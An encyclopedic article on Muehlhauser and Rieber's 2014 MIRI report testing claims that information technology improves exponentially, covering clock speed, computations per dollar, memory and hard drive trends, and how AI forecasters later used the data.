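# Muehlhauser and Rieber's 2014 report on exponential trends in information technology

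## Claims of exponential progress in computing before 2014

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* is a short report by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, published it on its blog on 12 May 2014. It checks six measures of computer hardware against the claim, spread by several popular books, that all information technology improves exponentially.

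### What "exponential" means

In everyday speech "exponential" often means little more than "fast". In mathematics a quantity y grows exponentially if

y = y0·e^(kt)

where y0 is its starting value, t is the time in years and k is a constant. Everything hangs on k staying constant. It need not be large: money in a savings account at a fixed interest rate grows exponentially, and slowly.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives ln y = ln y0 + kt, a straight line with slope k. Writers on the subject therefore draw logarithmic charts, on which each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor and an exponential trend is straight. If the line bends upward, growth is superexponential, meaning that the yearly percentage increase is itself rising. If it bends downward, the percentage increase is falling, though the quantity may still be growing quickly.

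A continuous growth rate of k per year can be expressed as a yearly percentage increase (e^k − 1), a doubling time (ln 2/k) or a tenfold time (ln 10/k), which is about 3.3 doubling times. Something that grows tenfold in 4 years grows by about 78% a year and doubles in a little over 14 months. If it takes 12 years to grow tenfold, it grows by about 21% a year and doubles in about 3.6 years. Both trends are exponential, but after 12 years the first has produced thousandfold growth and the second tenfold.

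When the price of computing falls, the amount a dollar buys rises by a larger percentage. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by 41% in a year, a dollar buys 69% more of it.

### From Moore's law to "every aspect" of information technology

Moore's law, the best-known exponential trend in computing, began as a narrow observation about chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component had doubled every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years, and by then he was counting components on the most complex chips instead. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) describes how other people later changed the claim. They changed the doubling time to 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever giving. They also applied the trend to the processing power of a chip, then to the power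 of whole computers, and then to the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Each change added an assumption. For instance, prices can't be inferred from transistor counts alone, because they also depend on competition and demand.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil went much further, writing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace." In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he limited the claim to basic measures of capacity and price-performance (how much a dollar buys), but made it sound more exact, writing that these measures "follow amazingly precise exponential trajectories."

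Kurzweil supported his argument in the 2005 book with many logarithmic charts. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists charts of memory per dollar, hard drive storage per dollar, processor clock speed and millions of instructions per second (MIPS, an older measure of processor speed) among them. The reviewer suspected that Kurzweil had cherry-picked his examples, since plenty of technologies had not followed his law. The 2014 report covers many of the same trends, so it tests Kurzweil's claims largely on measures he chose himself.

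Other authors extended the idea beyond computers. In *Abundance*, Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler list eight "exponentially growing fields", among them robotics, nanomaterials and medicine. They argue that almost every part of medicine has become an information technology, and that because information technologies are exponential, medicine is too. They make a similar argument about farming methods that draw on information-based sciences. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee write in *The Second Machine Age* that "technical progress" in general is "improving exponentially", but they except batteries, which they regard as chemical rather than digital devices.

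Muehlhauser and Rieber agreed with these authors that exponential trends are surprisingly common and that people are too quick to dismiss futures that sound absurd. But they complained that the books discussed these trends briefly and ambiguously. Muehlhauser kept meeting readers who had concluded from the books that all information technologies show roughly exponential trends all the time.

### The dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil

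A decade earlier, the same ambiguity had confused an argument between Kurzweil and Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had spent many years at Nokia. In his 2002 paper, Tuomi argued that nobody needed to worry about the end of Moore's law because the law had never been valid.

Tuomi began with Intel's processors. The first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. If the count had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more. A two-year doubling time misses by only about 10 million. But growth was uneven. Tuomi estimated a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 family arrived, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then rose sharply, largely because Intel had begun to put cache memory on the same chip, and cache packs transistors more densely than logic does.

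Processor speed also grew irregularly. The MIPS ratings of Intel's processors rose about tenfold in ten years, a doubling time of a little over three years, but they did not rise at all for about three and a half years after 1982.

Tuomi relied on price studies that adjust for quality, for example by estimating how much each feature of a computer adds to its price. The table gives the figures he took from one such study of desktop computers and the halving times calculated from them.

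| Period | Yearly fall in quality-adjusted price | Halving time given by Tuomi | Halving time the yearly fall implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

The last two columns differ because Tuomi made an arithmetic error. His halving times are the doubling times for growth of 18%, 34% or 41% a year, but a price that falls by those percentages halves sooner. Tuomi said that desktop prices never halved as fast as every 18 months, but the corrected figures show that they apparently did in the late 1990s. His main point still holds, because a single exponential trend has a constant halving time, and this one drops from 42 months to 16. Tuomi also warned that other methods of adjusting for quality gave very different results. In one estimate, PC prices fell by only 17% a year from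 1995 to 2000.

Tuomi had another reason for taking the word "exponential" strictly. In the mathematical sense, exponential growth depends only on the current state of the thing that grows. By Tuomi's account, the semiconductor industry had stalled several times and recovered each time because of a new market from outside, first calculators, then larger computers, then the IBM PC, then the web. A forecaster can't tell from a smooth curve through this history what caused the growth, or that the next new market might not appear.

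The organisers of the 2003 Accelerating Change Conference at Stanford announced that Kurzweil would debate Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton, according to Nanotechnology Now's press release *Technological Acceleration*. In a written reply to Tuomi, which Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which ran at a quarter of one MIPS and cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000. Kurzweil wrote that neither machine could have existed if Tuomi were right, and he accused Tuomi of trying to show that progress in information technology was linear.

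Tuomi had denied that the rate of improvement was constant, but he had not said this. Muehlhauser and Rieber think he was using "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil very loosely, and they point to a chart of internet service costs that Kurzweil presented in 2001 as an exponential trend. Kurzweil's own example supports them. If "several million" means four million, MIPS per dollar improved about eight-million-fold in some 35 years, doubling every year and a half or so on average. But the example has only two data points, which always fit an exponential curve perfectly, so it cannot show whether the rate stayed constant in between.

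This diagnosis does not settle the whole disagreement, because Tuomi also disputed the average rate of progress, which the two men measured differently. Kurzweil divided instructions per second by the price of the machine. Tuomi used price indexes for complete computers, including disks and memory, and doubted that millions of instructions per second (MIPS) was a sound measure of computing power.

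### Statistical tests of the exponential trend

After a decade of argument about charts, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, properly tested whether progress was exponential. They used six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had assembled in 2006, which measured information storage, bandwidth and calculations per second, each once as raw performance and once relative to cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, to punch cards and mechanical calculators. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes that the trend is exponential.

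Nagy and colleagues replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and slope, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, so growth is superexponential. The exponential hypothesis can therefore be tested by checking whether λ differs from zero. In all six series, the estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant, even after the team allowed for correlated errors in neighbouring years.

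A curve with a negative λ (a hyperbola) reaches a doubling time of zero in some definite year, at which point performance would be infinite. Since that is physically impossible, any such trend must break down first. The team therefore tried two other shapes. One was a pair of exponentials joined at a break, with the year of the break set by the fitting procedure so that nobody could choose it to support a preferred conclusion. The other was Kurzweil's own formal model, a double exponential rather than a simple one, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

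Nagy and colleagues compared the candidates using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. They judged these differences too small to identify a best model. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected the simple exponential in favour of the two-piece version in all six series. They therefore favoured superexponential growth but could not say which kind.

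This is strong evidence about the past century but weak evidence about any particular decade, because the team kept only record-setting data points. A period of rising prices would appear on the curve only as a gap. The team also warned that a curve that fits old data well may predict poorly.

In their next paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors and computer memory to aluminium and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. One rule was a generalised Moore's law, under which the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, and under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The team tested the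 rules by hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data available up to a past year, forecasting later costs and measuring the errors.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Devendra Sahal had suggested the reason for such a near-tie in 1979. If cost falls as e^(−mt) while cumulative production grows as e^(gt), eliminating t leaves cost proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost all 62 cases, so the two rules gave similar forecasts. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly sped up or stalled, but the database held too few such cases to show which would then be more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly ahead.

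Muehlhauser and Rieber cite the 2013 paper for their remark that exponential trends are surprisingly common. The paper supports that remark but also undercuts the idea that information technology is special, because although computing improves faster than brewing, the costs of both fall along curves of roughly the same shape. The different lengths of the data series explain the apparent conflict between this finding and the 2011 rejection of the exponential. A gently bending line can look straight over twenty years even if it is visibly curved over a hundred, and Nagy and colleagues themselves concluded that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short periods.

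Even then the forecasts are imprecise. The 2013 paper predicts that household solar electricity will cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, later built this uncertainty into the model. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which costs tend to fall at a steady average rate but each year's deviation from that rate carries over into the following years, so a technology that falls behind its old trend line has no tendency to catch up.

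### Why MIRI cared

The shape of these curves mattered to MIRI because hardware extrapolation was a popular way to forecast artificial intelligence. The forecaster estimates how much computing power a human brain has, extends the trend in price-performance, and finds the year when that much power becomes affordable. That year depends heavily on how fast price-performance improves. If computers still need to become a thousand times cheaper, it will take 12 years at a tenfold improvement every 4 years, but 36 years at a tenfold improvement every 12 years.

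MIRI's writers were already wary of extrapolating hardware trends. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon declined to assume that Moore's law would continue. Muehlhauser returned to the subject in May 2013, in a week when several journalists were writing about human-level AI and Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected it by 2040. In his MIRI essay *When Will AI Be Created?*, Muehlhauser doubted hardware extrapolation because software seemed to be the bottleneck. Even cheap computers as powerful as a brain would not be intelligent until somebody worked out what software to run on them.

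## What the report found in May 2014

Muehlhauser and Rieber examined hardware trends and left software aside. They reported that clock speed had stopped growing exponentially, while transistors per chip and computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. They also reported that growth in DRAM and SRAM capacity per dollar was slowing, and that a flood had interrupted the trend in hard drive capacity per dollar.

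### Clock speed and transistors per chip

Muehlhauser and Rieber show the first two measures on one chart, which they took from Samuel Fuller and Lynette Millett, the editors of the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). On the chart's logarithmic scale, transistors per chip keep rising in a straight line, but clock speed rises much more slowly after 2004. The committee behind the book put the growth in clock speed at about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, a doubling every 18 months, and about twofold per decade afterward.

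Intel's clock speeds also barely rose between 2004 and 2014. Sperling (2014) pointed out in *Are Processors Running Out Of Steam?* that the new Pentium chips of 2004 ran at 3.6 gigahertz (billions of cycles per second), and the i7 chips of 2014 ran at 3.5 gigahertz, or 3.9 with a temporary boost. Another decade of hundredfold growth would have taken them to 360 gigahertz.

The obstacle was heat. A chip's power consumption, all of which ends up as heat, is proportional to its clock speed f and to the square of its supply voltage V:

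P ∝ f·V²

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. The National Research Council committee explains that if designers reduce every dimension and the voltage by a factor κ, typically 1.4, then κ² times as many logic gates (about twice as many) fit into the same area, each can switch κ times faster, and each switch uses κ³ times less energy. The heat from each square millimetre is multiplied by κ² × κ ÷ κ³, which equals 1. For decades, chipmakers could therefore double the number of gates and raise the clock speed without producing more heat in the same area.

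Dennard's rule works only while the voltage keeps falling, and by 2004 engineers were struggling to lower it. At a fixed voltage, the energy of each switch falls by a factor of κ instead of κ³, so the same shrink and the same increase in speed double the heat from each square millimetre. Chips were already hot because designers had been raising clock speeds faster than the rule allowed. The committee put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip.

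Designers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. By the power formula, lowering both the clock speed and the voltage of a core by 20% cuts its power to 0.8³ of the original, or about half. Two such cores use roughly as much power as the original one and can do up to 1.6 times as much work, but only if the software keeps both busy. The committee found that programmers could use two or even four cores by running a separate task on each, but had mostly not learned to split a single task between them. A rising transistor count therefore no longer meant that a given program would run much faster.

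Muehlhauser and Rieber write that transistors per chip kept growing "via the jump from single-core to multicore processors". The causation was closer to the reverse. As transistors kept shrinking, more of them fit on each chip, and engineers used them to build multicore processors.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Rieber correct the clock speed chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil based his trend line for 2001 to 2016, most of which was still in the future, on the 2002 edition of the chip industry's joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Actual clock speeds fell far short of that line. Muehlhauser and Rieber say that Kurzweil was well aware of the break in the clock speed trend, and they take this as evidence that he never literally meant "every aspect" of information technology.

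### Computations per dollar

Muehlhauser and Rieber found that growth in computations per dollar was "still exponential". Most people care more about this measure than about clock speed, and Kurzweil usually emphasised it too.

Kurzweil had published a chart of calculations per second per $1,000 from 1900 to 2010, but Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find his data or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. They started instead from Koh and Magee's 2006 data and added figures from four hardware websites (NotebookCheck, PCStats, Tom's Hardware and CPU-World). Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had already rejected a simple exponential over the long run in the Koh and Magee data. The combined series measures MIPS per dollar, adjusted for inflation.

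The finding on computations per dollar is the most important of the six for forecasting AI, but the report gives it the least support. The memory and storage measures each get a chart, while computations per dollar get a footnote and a link to the raw data. Muehlhauser and Rieber state no growth rate, though forecasters later calculated one from the linked data. Because Koh and Magee published in 2006, the figures for the years after clock speed stalled must come almost entirely from the websites. Muehlhauser and Rieber do not explain how they matched these figures to Koh and Magee's. If the websites recorded prices or MIPS differently, combining the two sets could hide a slowdown in the years when one would look for it.

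Muehlhauser and Rieber justify measuring progress in dollars by quoting the Research Council's remark that people who talk about scaling performance really mean performance per dollar. They leave out the committee's less encouraging remark, in the same chapter, that power already limited performance per dollar for many computers because supplying electricity and removing heat both cost money. MIPS per dollar of purchase price does not include the cost of electricity.

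They did not assume that the trend would last, and gave two reasons for doubt: dark silicon and the stalled move to larger wafers.

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay unpowered at any moment because the chip would overheat if all of it ran at full speed. It has the same cause as the limit on clock speed. If each new generation doubles the number of transistors but the power each one needs falls by less than half, a chip with a fixed power budget can no longer run them all at once.

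In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how much of a chip would be dark in future generations. They combined forecasts of transistor speed and power with data on 152 real processors and a model of how well highly parallel test programs would run on many cores, then searched for the best possible chip design. Using the industry roadmap's forecasts, they found that 21% of a chip would be dark in the generation due in 2012 and more than half in the one due in 2024. A later version of the study, *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, estimated that the dark share could reach half within three generations.

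Even the best designs ran the test programs only 7.9 times faster after five generations, about a quarter of the 32-fold gain that doubling in every generation would give. From 2008 to 2024, that is about 14% a year instead of 24%. This was an optimistic case. The roadmap's 2010 edition, eight years after the one that misled Kurzweil, still implied that clock speeds could quadruple by 2021. A more cautious forecast in the same study put the increase at 34% by 2018.

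Dark silicon limits what a chip of a given size and power can do. Computations per dollar could still rise if chips became cheaper, which is why the wafers were relevant.

Chipmakers cut chips from round slices of silicon called wafers, which were 300mm across in the most advanced factories. A 450mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, and LaPedus (2014) put the expected saving at about 30% in *Is 450mm Dead In The Water?* Intel's Brian Krzanich told Physics World that earlier moves to bigger wafers had cut costs by 30–40%.

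Muehlhauser and Rieber refer to "the halted production" of 450mm wafers, in which Intel, TSMC and Samsung had invested 18 months before. This is slightly wrong, since no chipmaker was yet mass-producing chips on such wafers. They cite the journalist Joel Hruska, apparently meaning an article reposted as tekhoblog's *This is what the death of Moore's law looks like* (2014), which describes a halt in development. In autumn 2012 the three companies had bought 15%, 5% and 3% of ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers. The deal also funded research into 450mm machines, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2013*. ASML then stopped work on them, but its spokesperson, quoted in Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK: ASML Pauses 450 mm Development*, insisted that it had only paused until it was clear when customers would want them.

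LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire, in *What Happened To 450mm?*, reported in mid-2014 that even Intel regarded the move to 450mm wafers as on hold until the end of the decade. Makers of memory chips did not want the bigger wafers, and toolmakers did not want to pay to develop two sets of equipment. An executive at the toolmaker Lam Research complained that he was investing heavily "to cut my market size in half".

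This setback is smaller than it may seem. If costs fall by 30%, a dollar buys 43% more, which is about one year's progress for something that doubles every two years, and the industry gets that gain only once. Hruska also warns of a more serious problem, which Muehlhauser and Rieber do not mention. The newest transistors, at 20 nanometres, were no cheaper each than the previous generation, at 28. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing finer patterns, was years late, and without it chipmakers had to print some layers in two passes. If transistors stop getting cheaper, putting twice as many on a chip doubles its cost.

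### DRAM and SRAM capacity per dollar

Muehlhauser and Rieber took DRAM prices from a textbook by Randal Bryant and David O'Hallaron and from the Performance Curve Database, an online collection of technology data. Capacity per dollar had followed an almost perfect exponential trend for many years, but its growth had recently slowed.

They support this with a passage from another textbook, by John Hennessy and David Patterson, which describes the slowdown in stages. For 20 years, the capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years. From 1998, it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. The table gives these figures as rates.

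| Period | Growth in capacity per chip | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years to about 1998 | fourfold every 3 years | 59% | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 1998–2006 | twofold every 2 years | 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 2006–2010 | twofold in 4 years | 19% | 4 years | 13.3 years |

Each row describes exponential growth, but the three together form a line on a logarithmic chart that gets flatter each time the rate changes. Over 20 years, the first rate multiplies capacity by about 10,000 and the last by 32.

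These figures are for capacity per chip, but the heading in the 2014 report is about capacity per dollar. The two grow at the same rate only if the price of a chip stays the same. If chips had also halved in price between 2006 and 2010, a dollar would have bought four times as much memory by 2010, and the yearly growth would have been 41% rather than 19%. So the passage does not directly confirm the finding, and the evidence has to come from the price chart. Muehlhauser and Rieber do not offer a cause, but in this passage Hennessy and Patterson blame the difficulty of manufacturing DRAM.

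The cost of SRAM dropped steeply from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown had lasted about two decades by the time Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote, so a few bad years cannot explain it, and they suggest no cause. All their SRAM data come from Bryant and O'Hallaron's textbook. But prices for separate SRAM chips are a poor guide to what most users pay, because most SRAM is built into processors and has no price of its own.

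### Hard drives and the floods in Thailand

For hard drives, Muehlhauser and Rieber combined data from Koh and Magee, from Bryant and O'Hallaron, from the Performance Curve Database, and from a web page on storage prices by Matthew Komorowski, whose prices they adjusted for inflation. The cost of a gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed some hard drive factories. Prices rose for a while and had been "comparatively flat" since.

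The floods killed more than 800 people. Estimates of the damage to the industry vary. The blogger mrb, in *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, wrote that Thailand made 25% of the world's hard drives and that flooding had shut down all of Western Digital's and Toshiba's Thai plants within a week. The online backup company Backblaze wrote that the damaged factories helped produce nearly half of the world's drives, a figure that may include plants making parts.

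Of the three buyers that Muehlhauser and Rieber mention, Backblaze, Intel and Joyent, Backblaze is the best documented. It offered unlimited backup for $5 a month, a price that depended on storage getting steadily cheaper, and it was filling more than 50 terabytes of new drives a day. According to its October 2012 blog post *Farming Hard Drives*, the price of its usual 3-terabyte drive rose from $129 to $349 in two weeks. Retail chains were still selling external drives of the same size for $169, so employees drove around the San Francisco Bay Area buying them and removed the cases. When shops set a limit of two per customer, the company asked friends and relatives across the country to buy drives and post them. Costco banned at least one employee from all its shops in the area. The Register reported the story in *Cloud company foraged for hard drives to stay afloat* (2012). Larger companies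 mostly passed on the cost. EMC, for example, announced price rises of 5–15%. Intel warned that the shortage could reduce its revenue by about $1 billion in one quarter.

Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives: Two Years and $1 Million Later*, from November 2013, estimates how much more the company spent on hard drives than it would have if prices had kept falling at their earlier rate. Backblaze paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not see that price again until September 2013. Had the old trend continued, its drives for those two years would have cost $1.78 million. Despite hunting for bargains, it spent $2.31 million, about 30% more.

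These figures show that prices were "comparatively flat" in the sense that they rose and then returned to where they had started, with no net progress in two years. Tom's Hardware's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices* also reported the return to earlier prices. Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote that a natural disaster had slowed this trend, "at least for now", whereas physics had stopped the trend in clock speed. Backblaze was less sure of the cause, and wondered whether mergers among drive makers and the popularity of tablets had also contributed.

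### How far the evidence goes

Muehlhauser and Rieber promised only "a few examples" to clear up a misunderstanding, and their method is good enough for that. Clock speed is a very clear exception to the claim that all information technologies improve exponentially all the time, and one such exception is enough to refute it.

Kurzweil's narrower 2012 claim, about capacity and price-performance, is harder to refute because clock speed measures neither. The case against it depends on the charts for DRAM, SRAM and hard drives, but Muehlhauser and Rieber give no fitted growth rates, error bars or significance tests, so readers have to judge by eye whether a line has really bent. If technology costs behave like the random walk that Farmer and Lafond later proposed, a few slow years will sometimes occur by chance. This is a bigger problem for hard drives, which have less than three years of data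 after the floods, than for SRAM. Someone could also still call all these trends "roughly exponential", and Muehlhauser and Rieber concede that this would be true under a broad enough definition.

Readers can't tell from six illustrative examples how common the exceptions are. The examples also aren't independent, since five concern silicon chips and three of the charts use data from the same textbook. Surprisingly, Muehlhauser and Rieber left out bandwidth, even though they had at least one series for it in Koh and Magee's data, and energy use, which had stopped clock speed from rising. They also left out algorithms, although a better algorithm lets the same computer do more.

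## How AI forecasters used the report, 2014 to 2017

Muehlhauser and Rieber had left a thorough survey to other investigators, and MIRI soon planned to do the same with most of its "strategic research". In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published a month after the report, MIRI said it would finish a few pending projects and then leave most such work to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and other groups, so that it could concentrate on technical research into making advanced AI safe. In its review of 2014, MIRI counted the report among 15 strategic analyses, alongside 5 papers and 54 interviews with experts, and noted that it had cut back this research as planned. The review mentions the report only by title, in a footnote.

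The people who did use the data were close to MIRI. Paul Christiano, a frequent MIRI collaborator, and Katja Grace, who worked at MIRI part-time, created AI Impacts, a website of research on when human-level AI might arrive and what that might be like. According to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015), a donation to MIRI earmarked for the site paid for a better version of it. MIRI planned to keep contributing articles until that money ran out.

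### Four estimates of the long-run trend

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four estimates of how fast price-performance had grown, one of them from the MIPS-per-dollar data behind the 2014 report. AI Impacts calculated two growth rates from these data. Over 74 years, MIPS per dollar grew by 14.2 orders of magnitude, or tenfold about every 5 years. From 2000 to 2014, it rose from roughly 0.2 to 630 (base-10 logarithms of −0.7 and 2.8), which is 3.5 orders of magnitude, or tenfold every 4 years.

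The Yale economist Nordhaus had made another estimate in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), which tracked 107 devices from mechanical calculators to personal computers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had plotted price-performance in a 2008 study of what it would take to emulate a human brain on a computer. Wikipedia had a table of the cheapest hardware that could perform a billion FLOPS, or floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal-like numbers) per second.

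| Source | Measure per dollar | Long-run tenfold time | Recent tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standardised operations per second | 5 years (from 1940) | 4 years (1980s and 1990s) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | 7.7 years | No estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 5 years (from 1940) | 4 years (2000–2014) |
| Wikipedia | FLOPS | 3.9 years (54 years of data) | About 3 years (from 1997) |

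AI Impacts concluded that a dollar had bought ten times as much computing roughly every four years for a quarter of a century.

The agreement in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources draw on much of the same data. Nordhaus wrote that he had found only one earlier attempt to measure long-term computer performance, by the computer scientist Hans Moravec, and he took much of his data from it. Koh and Magee, whose series Muehlhauser and Rieber extended, also relied largely on Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different collection, but AI Impacts suspected that it drew on similar sources. AI Impacts also called the Wikipedia table "dubious". Its researchers spent half an hour trying and failing to confirm the table's 2015 price, which was less than a tenth of the lowest price they could find themselves.

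Growth was also less steady than a single tenfold time suggests. Nordhaus found that performance per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80% a year after 1980. In the data from the 2014 report, a tenfold increase took about 20 years before the 1940s. Because that time later fell to 4 years, growth over the century was superexponential, as Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had found in the older data.

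### A sharp decline in the last few years

AI Impacts had further doubts about the 2014 data. It corrected a typo before drawing its chart, and it notes in the version of the page last updated in June 2022 that the linked data file is unavailable. The data also seemed to cover only central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The Wikipedia table switched in later years to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and offer more arithmetic per dollar.

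AI Impacts' most awkward remark for Muehlhauser and Rieber is that their figures appeared to "decline sharply in the last few years". AI Impacts does not explain whether price-performance itself fell or only its growth rate. Either would bend the line on a logarithmic chart downward, but the time per tenfold improvement, calculated from the first and last points, would not show the bend. As a hypothetical example, if all 3.5 orders of magnitude of improvement had come by 2011, the average for 2000 to 2014 would still be one every four years, even though the rate had been one about every three years until 2011 and zero afterward.

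Muehlhauser and Rieber called the DRAM trend "slowing". By the same standard, a sharp recent decline in MIPS per dollar should have kept them from calling that measure "still exponential". But the last few points, which came from the hardware websites, are the least reliable, since a few expensive or badly matched processors could have produced a dip. Without the data file, readers can't tell whether the decline was real or came from the choice of processors.

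Later evidence favours the report, at least for CPUs. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched processors' prices to their scores on an industry-standard set of test programs. Some of the prices came from CPU-World, a website that Muehlhauser and Rieber had also used. They found that the cost of computing had fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, with no earlier slowdown. However, they decided in advance that their trend line could bend only in 2005 and 2015, so they could easily have misdated a slowdown that began in, say, 2012. "Still exponential" was a fair description of the years since 2000 as a whole, but a poor guide to what was happening around 2014.

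### Muehlhauser's review of AI timelines

By October 2015 Muehlhauser was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. To inform its investigation of risks from advanced AI, he reviewed the evidence on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person (Muehlhauser 2015, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*).

In the original version, Muehlhauser cites the 2014 report in a note as an example of research on hardware trends, but takes no figures from it. He calls hardware trends by far the most discussed and most measured. Few people had studied software trends, which Muehlhauser and Rieber left out of their report. The one exception Muehlhauser names is Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which MIRI had published five months before the 2014 report.

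Grace examined logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She estimated that gains from better algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware. Over four decades, chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem, had roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Programs for solving logic problems had improved by only 5–15% a year in competitions.

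If Grace's percentages refer to growth on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold improvement in hardware comes with a further three- to tenfold gain from algorithms. A forecaster who extrapolates hardware alone would miss a third to a half of the total progress. But Grace warned that the data were noisy and that people tend to report on the algorithms that improve fastest. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* gives her estimate "with low confidence" and adds that machine learning had sped up by 2017. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance on AI benchmarks falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributed this to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms.

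Muehlhauser had several objections to hardware extrapolation. Estimates of how much computation a brain does differed by many orders of magnitude, and brains do not work much like today's computers. Good algorithms can also make up for weak hardware. He cites Grace's *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015), in which MoGo, a strong Go program, plays as well with enough hardware for 64 simulations as FatMan, a weaker program, does with enough for 1,024. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to shared his earlier view that software would be the bottleneck. Some forecasters added years to allow for this, but as far as he could tell, they were guessing how many.

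Muehlhauser found it interesting that hardware extrapolations and surveys of experts pointed to similar dates. But the experts had probably known Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations for years, so the surveys were not independent confirmation. Muehlhauser's 70% confidence interval for the arrival of human-level AI was 10 to 120 years. He thought that if he forgot this answer and was asked again, he might well say 15 to 90.

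In April 2016 Muehlhauser rewrote the section on trends more bluntly, saying that he and his colleagues were "inclined to place very little weight" on hardware extrapolation. He added that hardware and software are hard to separate. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had advanced because certain algorithms suited GPUs, which engineers had designed for other purposes, and he didn't know how much of the progress was due to the algorithms and how much to the GPUs. He also argued that operations per second is too narrow a measure of computing power. Better algorithms or specialised chips might matter a great deal without changing operations per second much, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate such advances.

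The revised version also quotes several dates from Grace's *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (2015), which assumes the tenfold improvement every four years that AI Impacts had just estimated. Muehlhauser was therefore quoting dates based partly on the 2014 data, but that data was only one of four sources for the rate, and the other three would have suggested the same rate without it.

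### The 2017 recheck

By 2017, AI Impacts wanted to know whether price-performance was still improving at that rate. The long-run data were too rough to show this. Grace (2017) explained that thousandfold errors are tolerable on a chart spanning fifteen orders of magnitude, but errors that large would hide a few years of progress.

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) used newer figures and concentrated on GPUs, which were substantially cheaper for the same performance than CPUs, supercomputers or rented cloud computing. It took launch prices and theoretical peak performance from Wikipedia, mostly for GPUs made by Nvidia and AMD. Price-performance in this set had grown at a rate equivalent to a tenfold increase every 10 to 16 years.

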